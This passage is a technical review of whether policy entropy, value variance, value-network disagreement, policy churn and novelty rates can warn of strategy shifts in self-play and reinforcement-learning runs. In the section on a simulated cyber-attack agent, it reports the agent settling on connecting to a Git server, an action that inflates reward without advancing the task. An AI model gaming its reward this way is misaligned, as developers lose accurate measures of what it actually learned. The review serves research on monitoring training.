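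These results support the idea of slowing down, but they provide less evidence about false alarms. Cavaliere and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if cooperation was no safer at the higher of two values of q than at the lower one. With strong selection, the chance of survival falls steadily as q rises, so an alarm would be correct in nearly every comparison. They also set the return rate to zero whenever the cheaters won, which builds part of the collapse into the signal. Each indicator series joined separate simulations at successive values of q, whereas an operator would have to read the signal from one continuing run.

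The method of adding one invader and timing its disappearance would also work in self-play. A developer could add a rival policy to a copy of the training population at a share of 1% and measure how fast it dies out. If the rival's disadvantage is 0.1 per step, its share falls to 0.01% in about 46 steps. If the disadvantage is only 0.01, this takes about 460 steps. If rivals took longer and longer to die out as training continued, this would show that the current strategy was losing its advantage. Like a monitor that counts a behavior, though, the test works only for a rival the developer already has in mind.

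### Hide-and-seek, chess and poker

Baker and colleagues logged box and ramp statistics in hide-and-seek, with separate counts for the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move. Shelter building increased the movement and locking of boxes during preparation, ramp use increased ramp movement during the main phase, and riding on boxes slightly increased box movement during the main phase. These statistics record the new behavior itself, and they did not measure whether any of the statistics changed before a shift in strategy.

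One stage set up the next, since seekers have no reason to use ramps until hiders build shelters. Each new strategy could therefore have served as a warning of its counter-strategy, but the lead time varied widely. At the training speed Baker and colleagues reported for their default setup, hiders began defending against ramps about two and a half hours after seekers began using them, and seekers began box riding almost three days after that. Fewer stages appeared when the environment varied less, so some of these warnings would have been false.

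McGrath and colleagues (2022) studied successive training checkpoints of AlphaZero, a chess program that learns through self-play. They tested whether a simple model could recover human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, from the network's internal activity, and tracked how the program's preferred opening moves changed. The study shows when concepts and habits appeared in a completed run, but it did not test whether they could be predicted in advance.

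Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to observing a sudden shift. Agents learned a three-card version of poker by self-play, and halfway through 20,000 episodes Kujur removed one player's option to bet, which left that player with no choices. Over 20 runs, the player's average result fell from −0.04 to −0.93 within about four episodes, as the opponent learned to exploit it. When Kujur stopped all learning at the change, the result fell only to −0.14, so continued learning caused most of the loss. When the player kept one real decision, the result settled at −0.07.

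In a version with neural networks, policy entropy dropped to nearly zero and the gap between action values widened after the rule change. Neither change could have come earlier, because the cause was a sudden outside event. The number of real choices left to the player did predict the collapse, and a designer can count these before changing a rule. This helps with planned changes to a game, but not with shifts that arise from the learning itself.

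No published study appears to have tested an early-warning signal in self-play by setting a threshold in advance and measuring the lead time and false-alarm rate. Policy entropy in language-model self-play and the strategies of coevolving populations with mutation offer related evidence.

The test would be easy to run in small games, where theory shows how to produce both kinds of run. Goll and colleagues' setup produces cooperation that ends. An experimenter could make cooperation last by letting the agents remember the previous round. Geng and colleagues show that a strategy of repeating what worked and changing what did not is then stable if the agents' discount factor exceeds c/(b − c), where b is the benefit of cooperation and c its cost. This threshold is 0.5 when b is three times c. With large batches, chance would seldom move these agents away from that strategy. Both groups would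 cooperate almost all the time for long stretches, so the cooperation rate could not distinguish them. An alarm based on the learners' values would have to go off only in the group whose cooperation ends.

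## Policy entropy and the variance of value estimates

Like the values that cooperating learners store, policy entropy and value estimates are available during ordinary training. Training software logs entropy at nearly every step, and any agent with a critic continually produces value estimates. Monitoring these signals takes little extra computation, so engineers often check them first when looking for problems.

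### Entropy of a choice, a batch and a strategy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the agent's choice of actions is. In one situation s, it is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in s, and the sum runs over all the actions. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. One that picks evenly among four actions has ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and one that takes its favorite 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time has 0.17.

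A training log usually shows policy entropy averaged over every situation in a batch, and the averaging method affects the result. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) averages within each response and then across responses, so every response counts equally. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pools all the tokens in a batch, so long responses count for more. Suppose a model has an entropy of 0.4 when it writes problems and 0.2 when it solves them. If its solutions grow longer and the problems' share of the tokens falls from a half to a quarter, the pooled average drops from 0.30 to 0.25, although neither entropy has changed.

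Averaging entropy over all choices also hides uncertainty at the ones that matter. If the parcel agent makes 200 choices per trip and only the one at the fence decides between strategies A and B, that choice adds just 0.0035 nats to the average even when the agent is evenly split.

Small changes in the entropy of each choice add up over a whole rollout, because the entropy of a rollout is the sum of the entropies of its successive choices. The exponential of an entropy gives the effective number of alternatives. With 75 choices of 0.10 nats each, a rollout has 7.5 nats, equivalent to about 1,800 equally likely routes. At 0.08 nats per choice, it has 6 nats and about 400 routes, so a one-fifth fall in entropy per choice removes more than three quarters of the routes. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about research agents that may use their tools 75 times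 or more in one task. One early choice can determine which sources such an agent consults for the rest of the task.

Many of those routes may be the same strategy with small variations. Measuring entropy over strategies requires sorting the rollouts by strategy first. With only two strategies, this entropy adds no information beyond the share of rollouts that use each one, since 0.20 nats corresponds to a 5% to 95% split.

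### What "value variance" can mean

People use the phrase for three quantities that have different causes.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of returns | Variance of the returns of many rollouts from one situation | Choices or chance events that change the outcome |
| Disagreement between value networks | Standard deviation of several networks' predictions for one situation | Too little data, or unstable training |
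| Noise in one network's estimate | How much one network's prediction for a fixed situation varies from update to update | Large updates, small batches, and side effects of learning about other situations |

A perfect critic would remove the disagreement and the noise, but the returns would still vary.

Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, shows where the spread of returns comes from. In an environment without chance events, all of it comes from the agent's own choices. Each step contributes the variance of the expected return across the actions the agent might take there, so a step at which every action is equally good contributes nothing. The spread therefore arises at a few deciding steps. If a step offers two options, the rarer has share ε and their expected returns differ by Δ, the contribution is

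ε(1 − ε)Δ²

Chance events in the environment also add variance. To separate this from the variance caused by the policy's choice of action, a researcher has to repeat rollouts from the same situation with the same action.

### One switch in both signals

Suppose an agent moves from behavior A to behavior B, B earns 1 more than A, and one step out of 200 decides between them. Let p be the share of B.

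| Share of B | Entropy at the deciding step | Effect on the 200-step average | Extra variance of returns, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0035 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

Both signals are close to zero before and after the switch, and peak when the two strategies are equally likely. A high reading therefore means that one strategy is already replacing the other. The signals give early warning only if their rise during the first few percent of the switch stands out from the noise.

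The variance of returns usually gives a later warning of a switch between strategies than the average return does. Suppose returns within each strategy have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the strategies' average returns is also 1, and each step has 1,000 rollouts. The measured variance then fluctuates by about 0.045 from step to step, and the switch adds more than three times that amount only when strategy B makes up about 16% of rollouts. If the log-odds of B rise by 0.1 per step, this happens 17 steps before B reaches half. The average return passes its own three-standard-deviation threshold when B is at about 9.5%, 23 steps before B reaches half. For roughly bell-shaped returns, the variance is more sensitive than the average only when the gap exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations. For the parcel agent, with a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, the switch adds at most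 0.0025 to a variance of 4.

The entropy at the deciding step has no sampling error, because a program can read the probabilities directly from the policy. But an operator who knows which step decides the strategy can log the probability of B there, which gives an equally early warning and also shows which strategy is gaining. An operator who doesn't know the step sees only the average entropy, which has moved by 0.001 when B reaches 5%. Logging the entropy of thousands of situations separately would avoid this dilution, but some of the values would jump by chance at every step.

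The variance of returns works better in some self-play games. When nearly every agent in a rock-paper-scissors population plays rock, nearly every game is a tie. If a share p plays paper, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the games has a winner, which is also the variance of the returns. At p = 1%, that is about 20 decisive games in 1,000, up from almost none. The average return would not show this change, and the operator doesn't need to suspect paper in advance. The signal is this clear only because rock against rock always ties. In a game where equal players often beat each other, the first decisive games from a new strategy would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

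Designers of training curricula use the same formula, p(1 − p), with p as the probability that the agent solves a task. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses this score, called learnability, which is low for tasks that are too easy or too hard. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that older scores, meant to measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible return, mostly tracked its success rate. Agents therefore spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered, so Rutherford and colleagues trained them on tasks of high learnability instead. This supports using the spread of returns as a guide to where an agent can still improve, but the spread can't show when improvement will come. A task decided by a fair coin toss, for example, always has the highest possible score even though the agent can't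 get better at it.

Li proves that for a choice between two options, entropy and variance together determine both the share of the rarer option and the gap in value. An entropy of 0.20 means a share of 5%. At that entropy, a variance of 0.05 means a gap of 1, and a variance of 0.0005 means a gap of 0.1. But entropy and variance are the same whether B's share is 5% or 95%, so only the direction of change shows whether B is arriving or A is about to disappear.

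Li also gives a filter that takes no rollouts to compute. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance in value at a step can't exceed one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. Steps where this bound falls below a chosen threshold can't be deciding ones. Steps above the threshold may not be deciding either, because a model that chooses freely among paraphrases has high entropy but no variance in value. Li proposes using the filter to decide where to run extra rollouts, and an alarm could use it the same way.

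### Why entropy falls

The better argument for treating falling entropy as a warning is that it means the agent is dropping its alternatives. Such an agent can't discover a better strategy and has little to fall back on if its current one stops working.

Luo and colleagues worked out how this happens in GRPO, a widely used method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. When the model picks one token 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, reinforcing the common token lowers the entropy a little, while reinforcing the rare one raises it 19 times as much. The common token is also sampled 19 times as often, so the two effects cancel if success doesn't depend on the choice. Entropy drifts down when the common token is overrepresented in the better answers, and up when the rare one is.

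When a policy switches between strategies, entropy at the step where it chooses between them rises as the new strategy becomes more likely, at least until that strategy's probability reaches one half. Before then, a steady fall in entropy at that step means the established strategy is becoming more likely.

The fall in entropy reinforces itself. As rare tokens become rarer, fewer of them appear in the next batch, so fewer updates can raise the entropy. Luo and colleagues also show that in long answers, a small change in the weight of rare tokens is enough to reverse the fall. In their tests on a math model with 7 billion parameters, multiplying the weight of the rarest tokens in good answers by 1.01 slowed the fall, multiplying it by 1.05 produced a steady rise, and multiplying it by 2 made training diverge.

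They then compared two long runs. In the first, which used a version of ordinary GRPO, entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy on competition problems peaked around step 1,000 and stayed flat. The second multiplied the weight of the rarest 10% of tokens in good answers by 1.1 whenever entropy was below 0.3. Its entropy stayed near 0.3, and its accuracy kept rising until step 5,000. The comparison suggests that the loss of entropy stopped the first run from learning. But entropy in that run fell from the beginning, so no particular step in the log could have served as a warning of the plateau.

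Verma logged the same slide in a search agent, whose entropy went from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while it stopped exploring.

### When a fall in entropy is uninformative

Entropy also falls in successful runs. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), earlier work on language models found a negative exponential relation between performance and policy entropy, so performance improves as entropy falls. A rule that flagged every sustained fall would flag most runs that succeed. Tai and colleagues therefore treat a fall as a failure only when the reward has also stopped rising.

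The step at which entropy collapses can also be misleading. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes a run that reused old rollouts and seemed to lose its entropy later than a run that did not. But a run can lose entropy later because it learns more slowly, so the runs have to be compared at the same training score instead of the same step.

Too much entropy is also harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this failure entropy explosion, in which noise swamps the learning signal. The paper associates it with a run whose answers began with varied wording and settled into rigid templates between steps 80 and 200. If this is right, behavior can become more uniform while entropy is high. A network that has lost its ability to tell situations apart can also have high entropy simply because it chooses almost at random.

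The most basic objection is that the designer often controls entropy directly. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward and shrink it on a schedule. For example, if an agent chooses by softmax between two actions whose values differ by 1, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.25 on a schedule reduces the entropy from 0.37 to 0.09 nats, although the agent has learned nothing new.

Other algorithms hold entropy fixed. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) describes the usual method, which keeps adjusting the temperature until entropy matches a target. The entropy log is then flat by design, so engineers should log the temperature, which changes with the value estimates. In a choice between two actions, for example, entropy depends only on the value gap divided by the temperature, so if the gap doubles, the algorithm has to double the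 temperature to stay on target.

### A cyber agent and a coder that trains itself

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct evidence that entropy can change before performance does in *Unveiling the Black Box*. They trained an agent to attack a simulated company network of 500 machines and recorded its policy entropy, reward and most favored action in each of 50 episodes.

| Episodes | Entropy | Favored action | Reward |
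|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | High | Changes often | Uneven but improving |
| 19–26 | Falls to nearly zero | The same action, from about episode 18 to 27 | Not yet falling |
| 28–50 | Nearly zero | A different action, to the end | Falls and does not recover |

Entropy signaled the fall in reward several episodes in advance, but the evidence that it signaled the change in behavior is weaker. The agent had already settled on one action at about episode 18, just before entropy began to fall. Nine episodes after the fall began, the agent switched to connecting to a Git server, which the researchers list among the actions that can inflate the reward without advancing the attack. By then entropy was nearly zero, and it stayed there for the rest of training with no further switch, so a low reading could not have indicated the timing of the change.

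The final switch also shows that low entropy does not guarantee stability, since the nearly deterministic agent changed its preferred action between two episodes. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* cites a theoretical result that low entropy limits the size of policy updates, which would suggest that such an agent changes slowly. Goel and colleagues describe the sequence as a predictive signal, but they set no alarm threshold and report no false-alarm rate, so their result shows only the order of events in one training run.

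Chae and colleagues measured entropy in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a self-play setup in which a single language model invents coding problems and learns to solve them. Entropy fell in both the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, but at different rates. It was consistently higher when the model was proposing problems than when it was solving them. Entropy stayed higher in a version of the smaller model that received no updates for proposing problems. The researchers think this is because ordinary self-play updates the model for both roles, which doubles the pressure on it.

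An alarm threshold from one model size or setup would therefore not carry over to another. Changing the goal of the game made less difference. When Chae and colleagues rewarded the proposer for problems that the solver gets right half the time, entropy hardly changed and validation accuracy fell by 2%. The proposer also wrote harder problems as training went on, but they did not test whether entropy moved before this change in behavior. They studied one self-play method, so the pattern may differ in others.

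### Noise in a single network

Agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value can change their choices because the estimates are noisy. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in agents that learn Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of situations. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, the figure was still about 5%. Over a run of 10 million updates, this comes to about a million changes per situation. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, the median answer was 1,000.

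Nearly all of these changes are unrelated to any change of strategy, so an alarm that counted them would sound continuously. A change in their rate could be more useful. Schaul and colleagues found more churn where the gap between the best and second-best actions was small. Suppose the noise in the estimated gap between actions A and B has a standard deviation of 0.05. If A's true lead is 0.1, B looks better after about 2% of updates. The figure is 16% if the lead shrinks to 0.05 and 31% if it shrinks to 0.025. If B slowly overtakes A, the rate would therefore rise before the switch.

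The same rise from 2% to 16% occurs if A's lead stays at 0.1 and the noise doubles. An alarm on churn therefore has the same weakness as an alarm on variance alone. An engineer would have to measure the noise separately, for example by training copies of a checkpoint on different batches.

Churn can also lead agents to discover new strategies. Schaul and colleagues removed deliberate random actions, and agents still learned well in many games because churn varied their actions enough. When the researchers also reduced churn, performance collapsed in most games. A low rate of churn may therefore mean that an agent is less likely to find a new strategy.

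Goel and colleagues tracked a related quantity, the temporal-difference error, or the mismatch between a value estimate and what the agent then experiences. In a smaller network, they let a defender disable the attacker's favorite exploit twice during training. At the first intervention, the error rose about sevenfold, while the reward dipped only briefly and the attacker switched to other actions. The error was therefore a sensitive detector of a change in strategy, but it did not rise in advance, since it matched the error of an undisturbed run until the intervention. It was also high at the start of the undisturbed run, and it stayed high when a different defender kept resetting machines at random.

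### When value networks disagree

If several value networks learn separately, their predictions should agree where experience is plentiful and differ where it is thin or mixed. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) make the best case for using this disagreement as a warning in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*. They trained simulated robots and maze runners to reach many different goals, and measured the standard deviation of several networks' predictions for each goal. The predictions agreed that nearby goals were reachable and distant ones were not. They differed most for goals at the edge of the agent's ability, which it sometimes reached by accident. As the agent improved, both the edge and the disagreement moved outward.

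In that experiment, disagreement marked the goals where the policy was about to change. But Zhang and colleagues also used disagreement to choose the training goals, and on most tasks the policy learned faster this way than with the methods they compared. Some of the later change at those goals therefore happened because training concentrated on them.

How much a disagreement between value networks affects behavior depends on the policy's temperature. Suppose one network values route A at 10.0 and route B at 10.1, and another has the two values reversed. At a temperature of 1, softmax policies based on the two networks would choose B 52% and 48% of the time, respectively. At 0.02, they would choose it 99% and 1% of the time. Hussing and colleagues prove more generally that the largest disagreement divided by the temperature limits how far two such policies can differ. An alarm should therefore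 track this ratio, which can rise when a schedule lowers the temperature, even if the disagreement stays the same.

They also come closest to testing disagreement as a predictor. Their method raises the temperature in situations where two networks in the same run disagree, on the assumption that separate runs would disagree there too. To support that assumption, they measured the correlation between early disagreement within a run and disagreement between runs. Across 18 control tasks, the method reduced the difference between the policies of separate runs by up to a factor of about 100. But a higher temperature makes any two policies more alike, so this result alone doesn't show that disagreement predicts anything. The correlation is with differences between runs, so it doesn't show whether disagreement predicts when a single run will change its policy.

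The normal level of disagreement also changes during training. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) reports that it starts high, when the networks are untrained, and generally falls as they learn. An alarm with a fixed threshold would therefore go off at the start of every run and might never go off again. High disagreement can come from limited data or unstable training, so *BCPPO* (2026), which trains agents to avoid undesirable outcomes, uses it only as a reason for caution.

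Disagreement may also be least reliable when an agent adopts a new strategy. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested world models, which predict an environment's responses. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the size of the prediction errors when the actions resembled those of the trained policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. The paper's result may extend to value networks, because a new strategy also takes an agent into situations that its training data barely cover.

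A calculation with the prisoner's dilemma shows that disagreement between value estimates could fall as a transition approaches. Suppose one of Goll and colleagues' cooperating agents has a second table of values, which learns from the same rounds but doesn't affect its choices. The first table starts with a value of 3 for defecting and the second with 5, while the true value is 17. Each defection closes 1% of the remaining distance to 17 in both tables, so it also shrinks the disagreement by 1%. By the time the first table's value has climbed from 3 to 5, the expected wait before cooperation ends has fallen from 1,260,000 steps to 200,000, but the disagreement has only fallen from 2 to 1.7. The disagreement correctly marks defection as an action the agent knows little about, but an alarm triggered by a rise in disagreement would never go off.

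No published study appears to have tested whether disagreement between value networks changes before an agent switches strategy. A test would need networks that do not influence training. In the work of Zhang and colleagues and Hussing and colleagues, disagreement feeds back into what the agent learns. The test would also have to measure disagreement in the same situations throughout training, including the one where the strategies diverge, and include runs in which the agent does not switch. Disagreement would also have to signal the switch earlier or more reliably than the gap between the two actions' values, which takes only one network to compute.

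## Novelty rates in open-ended training

A novelty rate is the number of behaviors per unit of training that differ from those already recorded. Operators can log it without guessing what the next strategy will look like, which is useful in open-ended training because that strategy may not have appeared in any rollout yet. By contrast, policy entropy and value estimates describe choices the agent is already making.

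### How to count new behavior

The usual method comes from *novelty search*, which evolves robot controllers by rewarding them for behaving differently from their predecessors instead of for approaching a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, build it from four parts:

- a behavior description, which is a list of numbers recording what happened in a rollout;
- a distance between two descriptions;
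- an archive of the descriptions that counted as new when they appeared;
- a threshold that a rollout's novelty score must exceed to enter the archive.

For a robot in a maze, their description was the point where the robot ended up. The novelty score of a description x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors μ₁ to μₖ, among the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

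Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The novelty rate is the share of rollouts that score above the threshold.

Suppose a robot's rollouts are equally likely to end anywhere along a 100-meter corridor. With k = 1, a rollout is new if it ends farther than the threshold from every archived position. The table gives the share of new rollouts as the archive grows.

| Archived positions (m) | Threshold 2 m | Threshold 5 m | Threshold 10 m |
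|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 80 | 88% | 70% | 40% |
| The same and 60 | 84% | 60% | 20% |
| The same and 95 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| The same and 25 | 76% | 40% | 0% |

The robot behaves identically in every cell. In a real run, a lower threshold would also add more rollouts to the archive, so its entries would be closer together.

Because a larger archive leaves less room between its entries, many systems adjust the threshold as they go. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) points out that the settings for this adjustment determine how many entries the archive accepts but often go unnoticed. The rule in *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) raises the threshold by 20% when more than 10 entries arrive in an interval and lowers it by 5% when none do. A burst of new behavior therefore makes the next burst harder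 to detect, and it takes about four empty intervals to undo one increase. Engineers who use such a rule should log the threshold along with the rate.

The description of behavior matters as much as the threshold. The parcel agent ends at the same place whether it goes around the fence or through the gap, so a description based on final position would show no novelty when the agent switches routes. Lehman and Stanley also tried recording a robot's position up to 200 times per rollout, which would separate the two routes but also many trivial variations of each.

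A novelty rate also misses a return to an old strategy. Once a rock-paper-scissors population has completed one cycle, all three strategies are in the archive, and later switches add nothing to it. Lehman and Stanley found that an archive holding only the latest 250 entries worked about as well as a full one for solving their maze. A monitor with such an archive could count an old strategy as new again once its entries had been dropped.

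### Does more variety mean that a switch is near?

The argument for a warning is that each new variant has some small chance q of being able to displace the current strategy. Among n variants, the chance that at least one can do so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in 1,000, the chance of a switch is 9.5% with 100 variants and 18% with 200. Doubling the novelty rate nearly doubles that chance, but a high novelty rate is weak evidence of a coming switch when switches are rare. If 2% of monitoring windows normally precede a transition, about 4% of high-novelty windows would.

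The calculation also assumes that q stays the same as variety increases, but the extra variants may be noise. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a way to separate noise from adaptation in a simulated ecosystem. A shadow copy of the simulation runs with selection switched off, so its species rise and fall by chance. Species with an activity score (a measure of accumulated success) between 10 and 50 were about equally common in both simulations. Only species scoring above 50 were likely to have succeeded through adaptation, whereas other studies of the same ecosystem had used a threshold of 10. An engineer could create a similar control for a training run, for example by training a copy of a checkpoint with rewards shuffled among rollouts.

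*Genesis* (2026), a platform for open-ended evolution without a reward, measures the fraction of genome edits that persist for more than 500 generations. It counts a run as sustained if the median fraction is at least 0.1. The measure identifies lasting changes well, but only 500 generations after they appear.

A single variant is enough for a switch, even when the novelty is real. Suppose the robot's archive is full at the 10-meter threshold, and the robot finds a door to a second corridor of the same length. Suppose also that each step has 1,000 rollouts, and that the share going through the door grows as strategy B's did after its chance discovery, from 0.01% to one half in 92 steps. About nine rollouts have gone through the door by step 23, and about 100 by step 46. The second corridor has room for at most ten entries, so nearly all the novelty comes before step 46.

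Novelty gives an excellent warning in this case only because nothing else is new. If ordinary rollouts were still adding 20 entries per step, they would add about 460 by step 23, with a standard deviation of about 21, and the few extra entries from the door would be undetectable against that variation. Open-ended training is meant to keep producing new behavior, so a high background rate of novelty is likely.

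The switch can also raise the novelty rate. If the door led to a huge open area, nearly every rollout through it would end somewhere new, and the novelty rate would rise by about the fraction of rollouts that go through the door. This increase would track the spread of the new strategy but would not have predicted its discovery.

### Novelty and breakthroughs in search systems

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments show that a search can keep finding new behaviors without solving the task. In a difficult maze with outer walls, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. When they removed two of the walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100, because a robot could keep ending in new places outside without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding progress toward the goal did no better in the open maze, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

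*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied searches in which a language model proposes new versions of earlier solutions. Neither the average novelty of the proposals nor the novelty of the first generation was significantly related to final performance. The study defined a breakthrough as any improvement on the best solution so far, and found that good searches made frequent small improvements instead of rare large ones. It compared whole searches, so it does not show whether novelty rises shortly before a breakthrough.

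In environment-generating systems, the tasks themselves can be new. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes a system that generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, adds only the most novel ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains an agent on each. Its progress measure, ANNECS, counts a new course only if the system eventually solves it. This excludes impossible courses, but ANNECS cannot serve as a warning because a course is counted only after it has been solved.

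No published study appears to show whether the novelty rate rises before breakthroughs in novelty search, environment-generating systems, or quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best solution found for each kind of behavior. Testing this would require a fixed archive rule and runs without a breakthrough for comparison.

### The Tangled Nature model

Stronger evidence comes from a model of evolving populations that asks what a new type does to the types already present. Jensen (2018), in *Tangled Nature*, reviews the model, in which each individual's type is a string of L genes with values of +1 or −1. A table J, drawn at random and then fixed, gives the effect of every type on every other, usually between −1 and 1. The weight of type S is

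H(S) = (k/N) Σ J(S, S′) n(S′) − μN

where N is the total population, n(S′) is the number of individuals of type S′, k is the strength of the interactions and μ is the effect of crowding. A randomly chosen individual reproduces with probability e^H / (1 + e^H), and another dies with a fixed probability. Each gene of an offspring can flip, which creates a mutant.

A small difference in interactions can decide whether a mutant spreads, even when two mutants are equally new. Suppose two types, X and Y, each make up half the population and help each other with J = 0.7. With k = 40 and a death probability of 0.4, their numbers hold steady when their reproduction probability is also 0.4, which requires crowding to lower H by about 14.4. If X helps a mutant Z by 0.5 and Y helps it by 0.3, Z's reproduction probability is 83%, and its numbers nearly triple each generation. If they help it by 0.4 and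 0.2 instead, the probability is 8% and Z soon dies out. These figures ignore further mutations.

The population changes abruptly even though the mutation rate is constant. In one of the runs that Jensen shows, each of 20 genes flips with probability 0.0125, so about 22% of offspring differ from their parent. The population still spends long periods in configurations where a few common types, surrounded by rare mutants, remain stable in number, then moves quickly to another such configuration.

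These jumps also become rarer. Jensen reports that they occur at a roughly constant rate in the logarithm of time, so about as many happen between generations 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000. The rate per generation is therefore about ten times lower in the later period, even though the mutation rate stays the same and the diversity of types slowly rises. An alarm based on high diversity would go off more often as jumps became less likely.

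*Tangent map intermittency as an approximate analysis of intermittency* (Diaz-Ruelas, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) estimates how long a configuration lasts. With other factors fixed, the duration is proportional to 1/√(md), where m is the probability that a reproduction produces a mutant and d is the difference between the average interaction among existing types and the average that includes nearby mutants. Doubling m shortens the duration by about 30%. The formula gives the right order of magnitude in simulations, but the quantity under the square root sometimes has the wrong sign, so the estimate is only rough.

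### Forecasting the jumps

Cairoli, Piovani and Jensen (2014), in *Forecasting transitions in systems with high dimensional stochastic complex dynamics*, developed a warning signal for this model. Piovani, Grujić and Jensen (2015), in *Transitions in systems with High-Dimensional Stochastic Complex Dynamics*, extended the tests to a second model. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the random births, deaths and mutations with their average effects. The counts of all types, written as a list n, then change by T(n)n per step, where T is a matrix computed from the model's rules.
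2. Find the current configuration n* by averaging the simulated counts over 100 generations. If T(n*)n* is not close to zero, the population has not settled, so average again.
3. Compute the stability matrix M. Its entry in row i and column j gives the effect of one extra individual of type j on the growth of type i. The matrix includes types that have no individuals yet.
4. Find the unstable directions, which are the combinations of changes that M makes grow. In mathematical terms, they are eigenvectors e whose eigenvalues have a positive real part.
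5. At each step, measure how far the population has moved along them:

Q = the largest value of |(n − n*) · e| over all unstable directions

The 2014 version also multiplies each term by the growth expected in the next time unit. An alarm goes off when Q passes a threshold.

Q differs from a measure of variability. Suppose that Z alone is the unstable direction in the example with X and Y. If chance moves 20 individuals from X to Y, the counts are at a distance of 28 from n*, but Q is zero. If 20 individuals of Z appear instead, the distance and Q are both 20. Jensen reports that fluctuations in the total population or in the counts of types could not serve as precursors.

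Cairoli and colleagues forecast 85–87% of the transitions. Averaged over 13,000 transitions, Q began to stand out about five generations beforehand, when the total distance from n* was usually still within its normal range. About 17% of transitions began when chance pushed the population out along a direction that was weakly stable in the averaged equations, which explains why the method misses some transitions. Piovani and colleagues found that it missed more as they increased the randomness.

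Piovani and colleagues' second model was the replicator dynamics with mutation. Without mutation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so no new strategy can enter. They used 256 strategies with random payoffs, and gave each strategy a 20% chance per step of passing 1% of its share to another. A strategy went extinct if its share fell below 0.1%.

| | Tangled Nature | Replicator with mutation |
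|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | Births, deaths and mutations | Mutations only |
| Lead time | 2–5 generations in over half the cases | Tens of steps |
| False alarms | Fewer at higher thresholds | None at the thresholds tested |
| Missed transitions | More at higher thresholds | More at higher thresholds |

The replicator model gave no false alarms, plausibly because once a mutation introduces a strategy that can grow, its growth is nearly deterministic and later mutations seldom reverse it. In Tangled Nature, a promising newcomer can still die out by chance while it is rare.

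The lead times depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for the alarm and the transition. In Tangled Nature, these were Q = 20 and a distance of 150 from n*. The mutant Z, whose numbers nearly triple each generation, would need about two generations to grow from 20 to 150. In the replicator model, the thresholds were 0.01 and 0.05. If the unstable direction is mostly one newcomer, using the half-share rule would put the transition later and lengthen the lead time for the same alarm.

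Piovani and colleagues counted a false alarm when Q rose above the threshold and fell back before a transition. They compared the number of false alarms with the number of transitions, not with the length of the quiet periods. This lets one estimate how often an alarm is right, but only in systems where transitions are as common as in theirs.

### What a training run would have to supply

The method relies on knowing the interactions between all types, including those that have not appeared. Piovani and colleagues tested how much error it tolerates by adding random errors of about 0.2 to interactions that range from −1 to 1. The method still forecast about 70% of Tangled Nature transitions, with fewer than 20% false alarms. Results for the replicator model were similar.

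The state of a deep-learning run is a set of continuously changing weights, with no list of possible types and no fixed table of their interactions. A stability matrix for 256 types has about 65,000 entries, while one for a network with a million weights would have a trillion, and it would change during training. Even a complete matrix would only describe how the weights move, and the researcher would still have to work out which directions correspond to a new strategy.

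Training a population of separate policies comes closer to the models. A developer could estimate the interactions by having the policies play each other. With 20 policies, playing 1,000 games for each of the 190 pairs would take 190,000 games. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, each average payoff would have a standard error of at most about 0.03, well below the error of 0.2 that the forecasting method tolerated. But the payoffs of policies that do not yet exist would still be unknown.

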